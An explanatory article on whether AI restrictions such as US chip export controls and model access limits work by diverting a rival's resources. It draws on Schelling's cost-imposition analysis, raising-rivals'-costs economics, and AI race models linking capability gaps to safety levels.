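# AI safety measures and restrictions as a way to divert an adversary's resources

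## What it means to justify a restriction by a rival's spending

Governments and companies restrict artificial intelligence (AI) by banning exports of the chips it runs on, limiting who may use the most capable systems, and occasionally holding back their own development. Supporters mostly defend these restrictions for what they prevent. A less familiar defence is that they make a rival spend resources. Even if the rival gets around a restriction, doing so may use up money, skilled people or time that it would otherwise have put to more harmful use.

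US policy on selling chips to China is the main case. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Most of those chips then came from US firms such as Nvidia. China has meanwhile been building its own chip industry. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against a workaround, renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Within weeks three of China's largest technology companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

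Defenders of the controls tend to count such spending as a success. The controls aim to "raise costs, slow timelines, and limit capability", according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Critics, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, see the same budgets as new income for Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarizes their position as a claim that tighter controls would only speed China's path to self-reliance.

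### Compute, model weights and export controls

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. US officials singled it out because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger training runs produce more capable models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that if this pattern holds, a country needs advanced chips to develop and deploy AI at scale. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers guard their weights closely because anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

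Export controls are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology to named countries or firms. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American ones. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, distinguishes controls on products, based on what they can do, from controls on buyers. The best-known buyer control is the Entity List, which names companies and people to whom exporters may send specified items only with a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, equipment or software. As an example, Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the 2022 controls, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that if a Chinese firm designs a high-end AI chip, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may not make it and sell it back to China. The 2022 controls also cover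 parts for chipmaking tools and the work of US citizens on advanced Chinese production lines. Steinfeld notes that model weights first came under US export controls in January 2025.

"Diversion" has two meanings in chip policy. Trade officials use it for goods that leave the exporter lawfully, or seem to, and end up with a forbidden buyer. Rhodium Group uses it this way when it describes countries through which chips leak to China as having a high diversion risk. In the argument about a rival's spending, diversion means the movement of the rival's own money, people or time from one use to another. "Smuggling" is a plainer word for the first meaning, and using it keeps the two distinct. Smuggling can reduce this second kind of diversion, because a company that can buy smuggled chips has less reason to pay for domestic replacements, though FDD points out that smuggled chips often carry large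 markups.

### Denial, deterrence and diversion

A restriction can deny a rival a capability, deter it from an action, or divert its resources. Officials often treat these aims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

Estevez's rationale for the 2022 controls was denial. He said they were "purely about national security" and rejected the view that they aimed at the economic destruction of China. By that standard, a measure's success depends on its direct effect on the capability it targets: how many advanced chips fail to arrive, and how much less compute the rival has as a result.

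Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect failure or harm. Strategists call making it expect failure "deterrence by denial", which differs from simply withholding a chip because it works by influencing a decision. The blogger Noah Smith had expected Washington to keep chip controls in reserve, as a threat against an attack on Taiwan. Such a threat is useful only while there is something left to cut off. When Smith put his view to the historian Chris Miller in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller answered that the case for waiting looked weak after US sanctions failed to deter Russia from attacking Ukraine. *Silicon Triangle*, from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, still identifies deterrent options in China's dependence on US and allied chip technology.

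The diversion effect is the change in what a rival can do elsewhere because the measure drew resources away. It depends on how the rival responds. A rival that simply goes without advanced chips suffers the full direct effect but diverts nothing. Heavy spending on replacements diverts a great deal, but it may in time undo the denial. It also makes the rival less dependent on foreign supply, which weakens any later threat to cut that supply off. A government therefore cannot assume that success at one of the three aims brings it closer to the others.

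A government practices cost imposition when it chooses a measure because the rival's response will be expensive. The idea comes from Cold War military planning. Kenneth Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, defines it in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (2014) as choosing weapons, deployments and ways of operating that lead an adversary into greater hardship, "fiscal or otherwise". He judges a measure by the hardship differential, the gap between the burden on the rival and the burden on the side that takes the measure.

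It is harder to say whether Washington adopted chip controls in this spirit. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech given three weeks before the October controls, Sullivan (2022) called export controls an asset that could "impose costs on adversaries". His example was Russia, whose army had resorted to chips from dishwashers. That example shows harm to the quality of Russia's weapons, but it is little evidence of where Russia found the money. For advanced chips, he set a goal of denial in the same speech, to keep as large a lead as possible.

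FDD's use of "costs" is similarly ambiguous. FDD argues in its brief that Chinese firms using inferior chips need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to reach the same performance. These burdens fall on Chinese AI itself, so they are part of the direct effect. They become diversion only if China covers them with resources from elsewhere.

### Four kinds of measure and several kinds of adversary

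Chip export controls divert resources when the rival pays to replace what it can no longer buy, by building factories, smuggling, or renting chips abroad. Threatening to sabotage a state's AI projects, by cyberattack or by physical damage to a data centre, could push it to spend on protection and spare capacity instead of on training.

Safeguards and access limits on models usually operate on a smaller scale. Developers close suspicious accounts, keep weights secret, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and try to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. People who want to misuse or copy the model must then spend time getting around these barriers or switch to an easier target, which researchers call displacement. At the level of states, limits on models can add to the effect of limits on chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic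 alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relays a CNBC report that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could together widen the gap between leading US and Chinese models through 2027.

A state's own restraint is the least obvious way to divert a rival's resources, because the burden falls first on the state that holds back. Any diversion depends on how the rival reacts. Under less pressure, the rival might move money from the race into safety work or out of AI altogether, but it might equally spend more to catch up while it can. Rhodium Group links restraint to chip controls when it describes the position of the AI company Anthropic and others who favour strict controls. They hold that AI able to build its own successors may be dangerous enough to justify speed limits, and on that premise the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too. How much a state could lose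 by holding back depends partly on how long a lead in AI lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI advantages last months, not decades, and that this changes the calculation for anyone who would give up regulation to race.

The adversary may be a state, a competing firm, or a criminal or terrorist group. A state can tax, borrow and direct companies, so it may be able to raise spending on one programme without visibly cutting another. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* contrasts China's technology conglomerates, which have other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips, with small laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise funds. The new rule may lead a conglomerate to rearrange its budget, but a small laboratory's work would more likely stall, which is denial rather than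 diversion. Criminal and terrorist groups generally have fewer people and less money than states or firms, so lost hours may hurt them more, but many can also switch targets easily.

"China" in the opening case is several actors. When Tencent buys from Huawei instead of Nvidia, Tencent gets a worse chip and Huawei gets the revenue, so the money stays in China. The country gives up whatever else the engineers, factories and electricity used to make the Huawei chip could have produced, and the price Tencent pays is a poor measure of that loss.

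### Four questions for any claim of diversion

Ekman tells a story from his time as an aircraft analyst in the Pentagon. He was comparing two fighter programmes, one of them plainly better on capability and cost-effectiveness. A colleague countered that backing the other would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman had no reply, did not really understand the argument, and gave way. He later found that the phrase meant different things to different people, and that histories of the approach mostly record successes, with incomplete accounts and some doubt whether anyone had planned them. Someone in his position could have asked four things:

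1. Did the rival spend more than it would have spent anyway?
2. From what did it take the money?
3. What did the spending buy?
4. What did the measure cost the side that took it?

Only spending above the baseline, the amount the rival would have spent without the measure, can count as diverted. For Chinese chips the baseline was high. FDD notes that Beijing has financed chipmakers through a national fund since 2014, years before the controls, and Miller makes the same point. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, extends the point to chipmaking equipment. A senior US official quoted in CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* said that, on a scale of one to ten, China "was already an eleven" before October 2022.

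All this is a good answer to the charge that the controls provoked China's drive for self-sufficiency, but it also weakens the claim that they diverted China's resources. If China would have spent the money regardless, defenders of the controls cannot count it as a cost the controls imposed. They can still argue that each yuan now buys less, but that is a claim about the controls' direct effect.

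*China's New Strategy* traces Beijing's shift back to the US action of April 2018 against ZTE, a telecoms company that had sold equipment containing US chips to Iran. The "eleven" of 2022 may therefore be a starting point that already includes a response to earlier controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* credits the later controls with a further stimulus, as Chinese buyers turned to domestic chips. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has also in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to push companies towards Chinese suppliers. So some of the money now leaving Nvidia might have left even without the November rule.

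In the opening case, the money came from funds the three companies had already set aside for Nvidia. On the evidence so far, the immediate loser is an American supplier, and no Chinese weapons programme has lost funding. Miller observes that Washington likes China to buy US chips partly because money spent on them does not fund Chinese research. A finance ministry, by contrast, might fund state subsidies by cutting spending on warships, pensions or almost anything else. The other side would not welcome every such cut. Ekman lists areas in which a country could want its rival to be stronger, including command and control of nuclear weapons. A government worried about AI accidents would likewise have reason to regret it if a rival cut safety research to pay for chips.

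Opinions differ most on what the money buys. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, but its economy could not absorb or spread them. The article argues that Chinese firms can, and cites Huawei, which responded to US restrictions by developing its own operating system, among other things. FDD describes an AI industry stuck with weak substitutes. Both could be right at different times, since sales of a poor chip this year may fund the learning behind a better one later. Rhodium Group's scenarios allow for either outcome, because if Washington enforces its controls strictly, the size of the US lead in compute towards 2030 depends mainly on how far China manages to expand its own chip production. Chinese factories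 cannot currently keep up with demand, according to The Straits Times, so some of the redirected money may raise prices more than output.

The acting side's own costs are the easiest to leave out. Ekman's example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that some historians credit with imposing costs on Germany before 1914. Germany had to halt its shipbuilding and redesign the Kiel Canal for larger vessels. But Britain had the biggest fleet to replace. It retired 150 ships that its own reforms had made obsolete, and the new ships cost up to 30 percent more than the previous class. At least one assessment found that the two countries devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies, which would mean equal hardship for both.

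The most direct cost of chip restrictions is lost sales. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023), from the US technology policy institute ITIF, explains that chip firms need large sales to recover their initial spending, because the first chip costs billions to design and make while the millionth costs very little. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that a shrinking market share would reduce the revenue US firms need for the next generation of technology. The damage is not certain, however, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2024 CSIS analysis of thirty firms that found no negative effect on innovation.

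Other governments' reactions can also add to the burden on the country imposing restrictions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recalls that American efforts to enforce CoCom's rules on allied companies caused political crises within the alliances. China can also retaliate. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements, metals that US arms makers and many other industries need. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* treats this as blowback from the chip controls and predicts that the US government will spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to duplicate part of the supply. If that estimate is roughly right, the controls have diverted American resources too.

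## When a rival's costs are a gain: Schelling's analysis

The colleague who silenced Ekman assumed that a cost to an adversary is a gain to one's own side. The economist Thomas Schelling began *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967) with much the same belief and argued himself out of it. Another economist, Frederic Scherer, had written in a book review that he could not see the logic of weighing one's own costs against the enemy's when choosing a strategy. Schelling meant to correct him, but found that he had missed an important part of the logic himself.

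### Scherer's objection

Scherer accepted the principle in two situations. The first is when a rival has a fixed defence budget, so that spending to meet one threat leaves less for its other forces. The second is when the aim is to ruin the rival's economy. He thought recent history did not support the assumption of a fixed budget, and he doubted that the United States would be wise to try to ruin the Soviet economy. In any other situation, a government facing a new threat can raise taxes or reduce consumption and leave its other forces as they were.

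Scherer also complained that defence analysts treated too many problems as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Schelling shares the complaint but thinks fixed budgets are irrelevant. Neither deterrence nor surrender makes sense in a zero-sum contest, because both depend on an outcome that both sides would rather avoid. War hurts both sides even if their budgets are fixed. A contest to ruin each other's economies is not zero-sum either, if the losing side could go to war instead and war would be worse than ruin.

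A rival's costs therefore measure one's own gain only if the budget is fixed and the contest is zero-sum. Schelling works through the zero-sum case first because it shows what a cost is supposed to measure.

### What a cost stands for in a zero-sum contest

A planner who could work out the best moves on every front of a war at once would not need the idea of cost. If a raid made the enemy burn fuel, the plan would already account for the enemy tanks that stayed put on another front as a result. Real planners take one front at a time, which Schelling calls suboptimization, so they use a cost figure to stand in for what the fuel would have done on the other fronts.

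An attack can therefore be worth making even if it fails. The enemy may have used far more resources to stop it than the attacker used to launch it, leaving the enemy's other fronts weaker. Somebody once asked Schelling whether he would really buy a $100 nylon vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. He replies that the question is backwards. Anyone who values his life buys the vest, and the person buying the bullet should be the one comparing prices. If the vest is expensive, the bullet was a splendid investment, even though all it did was make someone pay for a vest.

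The method works only when resources can move between fronts, because using up troops and ammunition that could never have served elsewhere has no effect beyond the local battle. The enemy must also have time to adapt and a price system or some other way of allocating resources efficiently. Otherwise the planner has to trace where each item came from and what it would have done there, and the cost figure no longer saves any work.

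A fuel shortage that leaves enemy households cold does not weaken the enemy's army if the army keeps its full supply. The government suffers a real loss if it cares about its people, and otherwise the loss falls only on people outside the contest. Either way, Schelling would not count the cold houses as a gain, because they bring the other side no military advantage. By the same reasoning, a chip subsidy that Beijing financed by cutting pensions would be a large cost to China but no gain to a government worried about Chinese weapons.

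### The exchange rate between two sides' costs

Even in a zero-sum war, a planner needs some way to compare the two sides' costs. The rule that a measure is worthwhile if it costs the enemy more than it costs us is only shorthand, because "more" has to refer to effects on the other fronts. Schelling sees no reason why comparing costs at the market exchange rate, or as shares of national income, should give the right answer.

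C. B. McGuire, in the comments to *Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* (1967), works out such an exchange rate in a small example. Nations A and B play two zero-sum games at once. Each has one scarce resource, and each strategy uses a set amount of it. A has 12 units and B has 9, too few for either to play its preferred strategy in both games. With ample resources A would score 540 points in total, but with these limits it scores 505. At that solution, one more unit of A's resource would raise A's score by 37.5 points, and one more unit of B's would lower it by 20.

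At these values, A loses 37.5 points and gains 20 if it uses up one of its own units to make B use up one. The move is therefore worthwhile only if it uses up nearly two of B's units for each of A's. A should sell B a unit only for a price worth at least 57.5 points: 37.5 for A's own lost use and 20 for the advantage B would gain. A private exporter has no reason to charge for the buyer's advantage, which is one zero-sum argument for controlling exports.

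In practice nobody has such figures. Harold Demsetz, in the same set of comments, points out a related problem with agreements to limit military budgets. Major weapons have no free market, so if the Soviet Union said that the United States had overestimated Soviet spending, there would be no market prices to check the claim against.

### Missiles and sites

Schelling next accepts that the budget is fixed but drops the assumption that the two sides' interests are strictly opposed. A rival has a set sum to spend on missiles and on the sites that house them. If it spreads its missiles over more sites, it can afford fewer of them, but more will survive an attack. The missiles it owns are its first-strike force, available if it starts the war, and those it expects to have left after an attack are its second-strike force. A country that mainly wants to prevent war may be willing to see its rival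 build a good second-strike force, as long as the money comes out of the first-strike force.

Suppose this country invents a device, perhaps a new warhead ingredient, that makes every missile site more vulnerable. The rival knows about the device and can cancel its effect completely by adding defences to each site, such as smoke screens or police dogs. The only lasting change is then that each site costs more. Should the inventing country hope these defences are cheap or expensive?

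To answer this, let the rival buy X missiles at a price of 1 and Y sites at a price of *a*, out of a budget K, so that X = K − *a*Y. The attacker has M missiles. It cannot tell which sites hold how many missiles, so it spreads its own evenly and fires M/Y at each site. If a site survives one incoming missile with probability P, it survives M/Y of them with probability P^(M/Y). The number of missiles the rival can expect to have left is

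(K − *a*Y) × P^(M/Y).

One more site leaves less money for missiles but improves the odds for each of them. If the rival cares only about survivors, it keeps adding sites until the proportional loss of missiles equals the proportional gain in survival:

*a* / (K − *a*Y) = M ln(1/P) / Y².

The effect of a price change is easier to see in terms of S, the total spent on sites, which equals *a*Y. Substituting S gives

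S² / *a* = M ln(1/P) × (K − S).

If *a* rises while S stays the same, the left side becomes smaller than the right, and only a larger S can make them equal again. So when the price of sites goes up, the rival spends more on them and has less left for missiles, whatever its budget and the starting prices. Its demand for sites is inelastic, meaning that the quantity falls by a smaller proportion than the price rises.

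The table below shows the results for a budget of 100, an attacking force of 100 and a survival probability of 0.5. The first row has more sites than missiles, which makes sense because the attacker also has to fire at the empty sites.

| Prices | Missiles | Sites | Spent on sites | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile 1, site 1 | 44.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 12.8 |
| Missile 1, site 2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 67.3 | 4.2 |
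| Missile 2, site 1 | 22.2 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 6.4 |

Doubling the price of sites cuts the rival's missiles from 44.5 to 32.7, even though missiles have become cheaper relative to sites. If the rival had about 50 extra units of money, enough to get back to 12.8 survivors at the new prices, it would buy about 59 missiles and 45 sites. This shift towards the relatively cheaper item is the substitution effect, and by itself it would enlarge the first-strike force. Without the extra money, the higher price leaves the rival poorer, so it buys fewer of both, and its missiles drop from 59 to 33. This income effect is the stronger of the two in this model.

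Schelling guesses that raising the price of missiles would be even better, if the total burden were about the same, because the rival will use more of whichever item stays cheap. The last row of the table supports his guess. Doubling the missile price leaves the rival with 22 missiles, compared with 33 when the price of sites doubles, yet more of them survive. The table also shows a drawback to making sites expensive. About 29 percent of the rival's missiles would survive an attack at the original prices, but only about 13 percent would when sites cost twice as much. The force is smaller but also more exposed, so the rival has more reason to fire first in a crisis.

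Schelling says that a minor change in the model can reverse the favourable result for sites. In one such change, the rival sees some use in striking first and values each missile it owns at a tenth of a survivor. At the original prices, it buys about 50 missiles and 50 sites. When the price of sites doubles, protection is no longer worth the money, and the rival does best to put 98 missiles on a single site, so the same price rise now almost doubles its first-strike force. If a neutral country were selling the site defences, the country with the device could not know whether to press for a high or low price until it knew what the rival wanted its missiles for.

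### Hard missiles and soft ones

In the missiles-and-sites model, the rival only adjusts quantities. Schelling also has a simpler example in which the rival switches from one type of missile to another. Suppose a rival wants 50 missiles to survive an attack. It plans to buy 100 partly hardened missiles at $1 each, half of which would survive, for a total of $100. It could instead buy fully hardened missiles, all of which would survive, at $2.20 each. Fifty of these would cost $110, so it prefers the partly hardened ones.

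The other side then develops a device that would destroy three quarters of the partly hardened missiles instead of half. The rival still wants 50 survivors. One of several ways to get them is to use soft missiles, which are already 75 percent vulnerable, so the device makes no difference to them.

| Type of missile | Price each | Number needed for 50 survivors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hardened | $1.00 | 200 | $200 |
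| Fully hardened | $2.20 | 50 | $110 |
| Soft, at the higher price | $0.57 | 200 | $114 |
| Soft, at the lower price | $0.53 | 200 | $106 |

If soft missiles are unavailable or cost $0.57, the rival buys 50 fully hardened missiles. It spends $10 more than it had planned and gets half the first-strike force. Draining $10 from the rival might not have justified the cost of the device, but cutting its force from 100 missiles to 50 without a shot fired could be worth a great deal. The rival would have made the same switch if the hardened missile had cost $2.01 or $3.99, paying an extra 50 cents in the first case and almost $100 in the second. Schelling therefore values the drain on the rival's money separately from the change in its forces. The side with the device might even gain by subsidizing the hardened missile.

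If soft missiles cost $0.53 each, the rival buys 200 of them, which doubles its first-strike force from the planned 100 at an extra cost of $6. The rival hardly cares which type it buys, because the totals differ by only $4, but the other side faces either 50 missiles or 200 depending on that choice.

A planner who applies a fixed exchange rate to the rival's costs will get one of the two cases wrong, whether the rate marks those costs up, marks them down or counts them as losses. The only remedy Schelling sees is to trace the rival's reaction and look at what it buys. For chip controls, even an exact estimate of what Chinese firms pay for substitutes is not enough to determine whether the controls were worth imposing.

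### Coercion and diversion

Schelling then considers a threat to destroy something the enemy values that has little military use, such as its cities. Carrying out the threat would bring no military advantage, so the threat is useful only for what it gets the enemy to do beforehand. He distinguishes between using it to coerce the enemy into doing or not doing something, as its side of a bargain, and using it to divert the enemy's resources into limiting the damage. These purposes conflict, because a better-protected enemy has less to fear from the threat.

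The purpose of a threat should depend on how well it deters. If the threat is certain to prevent war, the side making it has no reason to want the enemy to build defences, and should hope that an adequate defence is impossibly expensive. If the threat would not stop an enemy that had decided on war, it can still divert the enemy's resources. The price of defence should then be low enough that the enemy thinks it worth buying, but high enough that buying it hurts the enemy's other forces. If the enemy thinks protection is hopeless, it will buy none, and the money spent on the threat is wasted. Anyone who later raises or lowers the price of defence may spoil a well-judged threat.

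Most real cases fall between certain deterrence and no deterrence. A government might want its rival to buy defences that look like a useful hedge but are too weak to undermine deterrence. Schelling thought this could apply to Soviet missile defence, and he cited Germany's heavy spending on air defence in the Second World War as evidence that a rival can be led to divert a lot of resources. He expected diversion to come with some loss of deterrence, since an enemy will not waste money on a useless defence.

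The enemy may also respond by building a force that threatens the other side's cities in return. It may find this as attractive a use of the money as defending its own cities, but the other side will strongly prefer that it spend the money on defence. The other side may regret provoking the counter-threat at all, however much the enemy paid for it.

A diversionary threat also has no value unless the rival learns of it and adjusts. In a zero-sum contest, by contrast, each side is better off if its rival fails to notice a new weapon or cannot adjust to it. Schelling describes a country that builds a purely offensive force in the hope that its rival will dismantle its own offensive forces and spend the money on defence. If the rival does not, both countries are left with offensive forces, which may be the outcome the first country wanted least.

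### A capability that both sides want

Some of what a rival buys benefits everyone. Schelling mentions devices that prevent nuclear accidents, reduce false alarms or make an armistice easier to arrange, and AI safety measures could be another example. A country might want its rival to have such things even if it had to supply them itself. Even so, Schelling finds a case in which a country could gain by threatening them.

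Schelling's example is a warning system that detects incoming missiles. One side threatens to feed false signals into the other's system, which might lead that side to launch a war that neither wants. The other side cares so much about avoiding this that it will pay whatever it takes to make the system safe. It gets a reliable warning system and pays for it by cutting forces that the first side dislikes.

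The effect of a higher price depends on how much accident prevention the rival gives up. Suppose the rival has $100 and buys 20 units of accident prevention at $1 each, and interference then raises the price to $1.50. If the rival cuts back only slightly, to 18 units, it spends $27 and has $73 left for everything else, down from $80. The side that interfered has to weigh a little less safety against a smaller hostile force. If the rival cuts back to 10 units, it spends $15 and has $85 left, so there is less safety and more money for weapons. A threat so severe that the rival gives up accident prevention altogether diverts nothing and deprives both sides of safety they wanted.

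Schelling also sees diplomatic reasons to leave such capabilities alone, because restraint draws attention to the common interest and makes the rival less likely to retaliate in kind. In his comments on the chapter, Robert Eisner of Northwestern University more bluntly described the warning-system case as a threat of mutual suicide unless the other side pays to avoid it, and thought it might explain what critics of American policy meant by atomic blackmail. Schelling added a footnote conceding that the example was extreme and chosen to dramatize the point.

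Eisner objected more broadly that all the strategic papers at the conference assumed each nation has a single set of gains and losses, whereas the people who make the decisions may value the outcome quite differently from the people who bear the risk. He also remarked that some of the resources a country spends on its military would otherwise have stood idle, so a country forced to spend them loses less than the amount it spends.

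Schelling concludes that an enemy's costs measure, at most, what the enemy has lost. Unless the contest is zero-sum, the other side can't tell from them how much it has gained, or whether it has gained at all. The warning-system threat might bring a gain or a loss, depending on how determined the rival is to keep its safeguards. In the missile example, the rival's opponent did much worse when the rival's cost was $6 than when it was $10.

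### Raising a competitor's costs

Firms have a more direct reason to want their competitors to face high costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market in which one dominant firm sets the price and a fringe of small firms accepts that price. Each small firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. If the dominant firm raises this cost, the small firms produce less at any given price. The dominant firm can then charge more, sell more or both.

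Salop and Scheffman compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive its competitors out and hopes to recover the lost profit later. Raising competitors' costs can pay immediately, even if they all stay in business. It may also cost the dominant firm little, as when a compulsory product standard shuts others out. In another example, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for everyone but hurt small firms most, because they relied more on labour than the dominant firms did. Ekman's hardship differential rests on the same idea.

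Raising rivals' costs is profitable for a dominant firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, with the firm's output unchanged. The size of the price increase depends partly on how customers respond. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market and the small firms' output rises by 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. If customers buy half a percent less when the price rises by 1 percent, adding $1 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by about 50 cents, so the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers would buy 2 percent less, the price rises by only about 20 cents.

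This gain comes directly from the competitor losing ground in the market where its costs rose, so it involves no diversion and does not depend on where the competitor finds the money. Customers pay the higher price, and Salop and Scheffman find that, unless the strategy increases demand, customers and firms taken together are worse off. A dominant firm can ignore that loss, but a government that borrows the argument should count it, because its own side includes consumers. The small firms may not suffer much, because they also sell at the higher price.

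Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory has traditionally dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. But much of the cost of replacing foreign chips is the fixed cost of building factories. Once a rival has built a factory, the money it spent gives it no reason to make fewer chips. A fixed cost reduces the rival's output only if it stops the rival from building the factory or drives it out of the business.

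### When crippling a foreign industry raises income at home

Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, examine how such measures affect the income of the country that takes them. They define sabotage as any measure designed to lower a foreign country's productivity, and their main example is the American campaign against Chinese chipmaking. In their basic model, two countries produce many goods using only labour, and customers buy each good from whichever country makes it more cheaply.

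Mild sabotage hurts the country that carries it out. The foreign producer becomes less efficient but is still the cheapest supplier, so customers at home pay more for the same imports. If the sabotage is severe enough to make the foreign producer uncompetitive, production moves home and raises the demand for labour there. Wages at home rise relative to wages abroad, so an hour's pay buys more of everything the country still imports. However, the country also loses by making for itself something that foreigners used to make more cheaply. The gain is larger than the loss if the two countries' costs were close to begin with.

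Liu and colleagues apply an extended version of the model to American data. The United States imports 57 percent of the semiconductors it uses, and they find that partial sabotage in this sector would lower American real income while comprehensive sabotage would raise it. In the wider sector of computers, electronics and optical products, complete sabotage affecting 1 percent of spending would raise real income by between 0.21 and 0.56 percent, with smaller gains if trade responds more strongly to costs. Making foreign exporters more productive would generally raise American income too, and is the better policy for goods that foreigners make much more cheaply.

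The foreign country in this model does not retaliate, and neither country gets better at making chips through practice, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such learning matters in this industry. The results are therefore a poor forecast of how the chip controls will affect American income over a decade. They do show that a restriction need not make the country that imposes it poorer, and that a weak one can leave that country worse off than having none.

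A government might hope to both raise income at home and divert a rival's resources with the same restriction, but these goals conflict. In the model, income at home rises because the foreign industry stops making the good, whereas diversion, as Schelling describes it, requires a rival that still thinks the effort worthwhile and keeps paying for it.

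## Race models: whether a rival cuts capability or safety

A rival that has to pay more for compute might cut its own safety work, such as testing systems and holding back those that fail. That work protects both sides, like the reliable warning system in Schelling's example, so it matters how much of the added expense comes out of the rival's safety budget.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a company that uses 50 percent of its compute to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. If such a company lost a fifth of its compute, scrapping safety research would cover only a quarter of the loss, and the rest would have to come from capability work or customer service. Losing the safety research could still matter. Gan assumes that half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, so without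 safety research it would learn half as fast. After a year, its systems would be about two-thirds more dangerous at any given level and pace of development. These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements.

Gan's is one of several race models, simplified mathematical accounts in which each competitor chooses its best response to the others.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

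A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams are in equilibrium when no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. The laggard would then win, with an expected value just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can add precautions until these two values are equal:

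*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a wider gap, the leader can be more careful without tempting the laggard to undercut it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the laggard's safety in this case is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. The table applies both formulas.

| Case | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
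|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Laggard falls back | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Laggard falls far back | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Leader loses ground | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 87.5% |
| Enmity halves | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |

A measure that cuts the laggard's capability by a quarter reduces the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 percent. The laggard also becomes slightly more careful, because losing to a safer leader is less bad. If the measure cuts the leader's capability instead, the risk goes up. So a country that is behind in AI could make a disaster more likely by slowing the country ahead of it.

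The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety of 0.44 and a team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.33, so the weaker team is less careful. A publicly announced restriction would also change what each team expects of the other, and this formula leaves that out.

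### Laggards that can still win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a trailing team that neglects safety does no damage, because the more capable team always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax both assumptions. They relax the first by adding luck, controlled by a parameter called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 10, a state that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting its safety effort wins 88 percent of the time, and at 5 it wins 73 percent. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

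In race models, the loser's precautions can also affect the outcome, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests along the way. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state benefits less from its own caution and the loser is often the weaker and less careful of the two.

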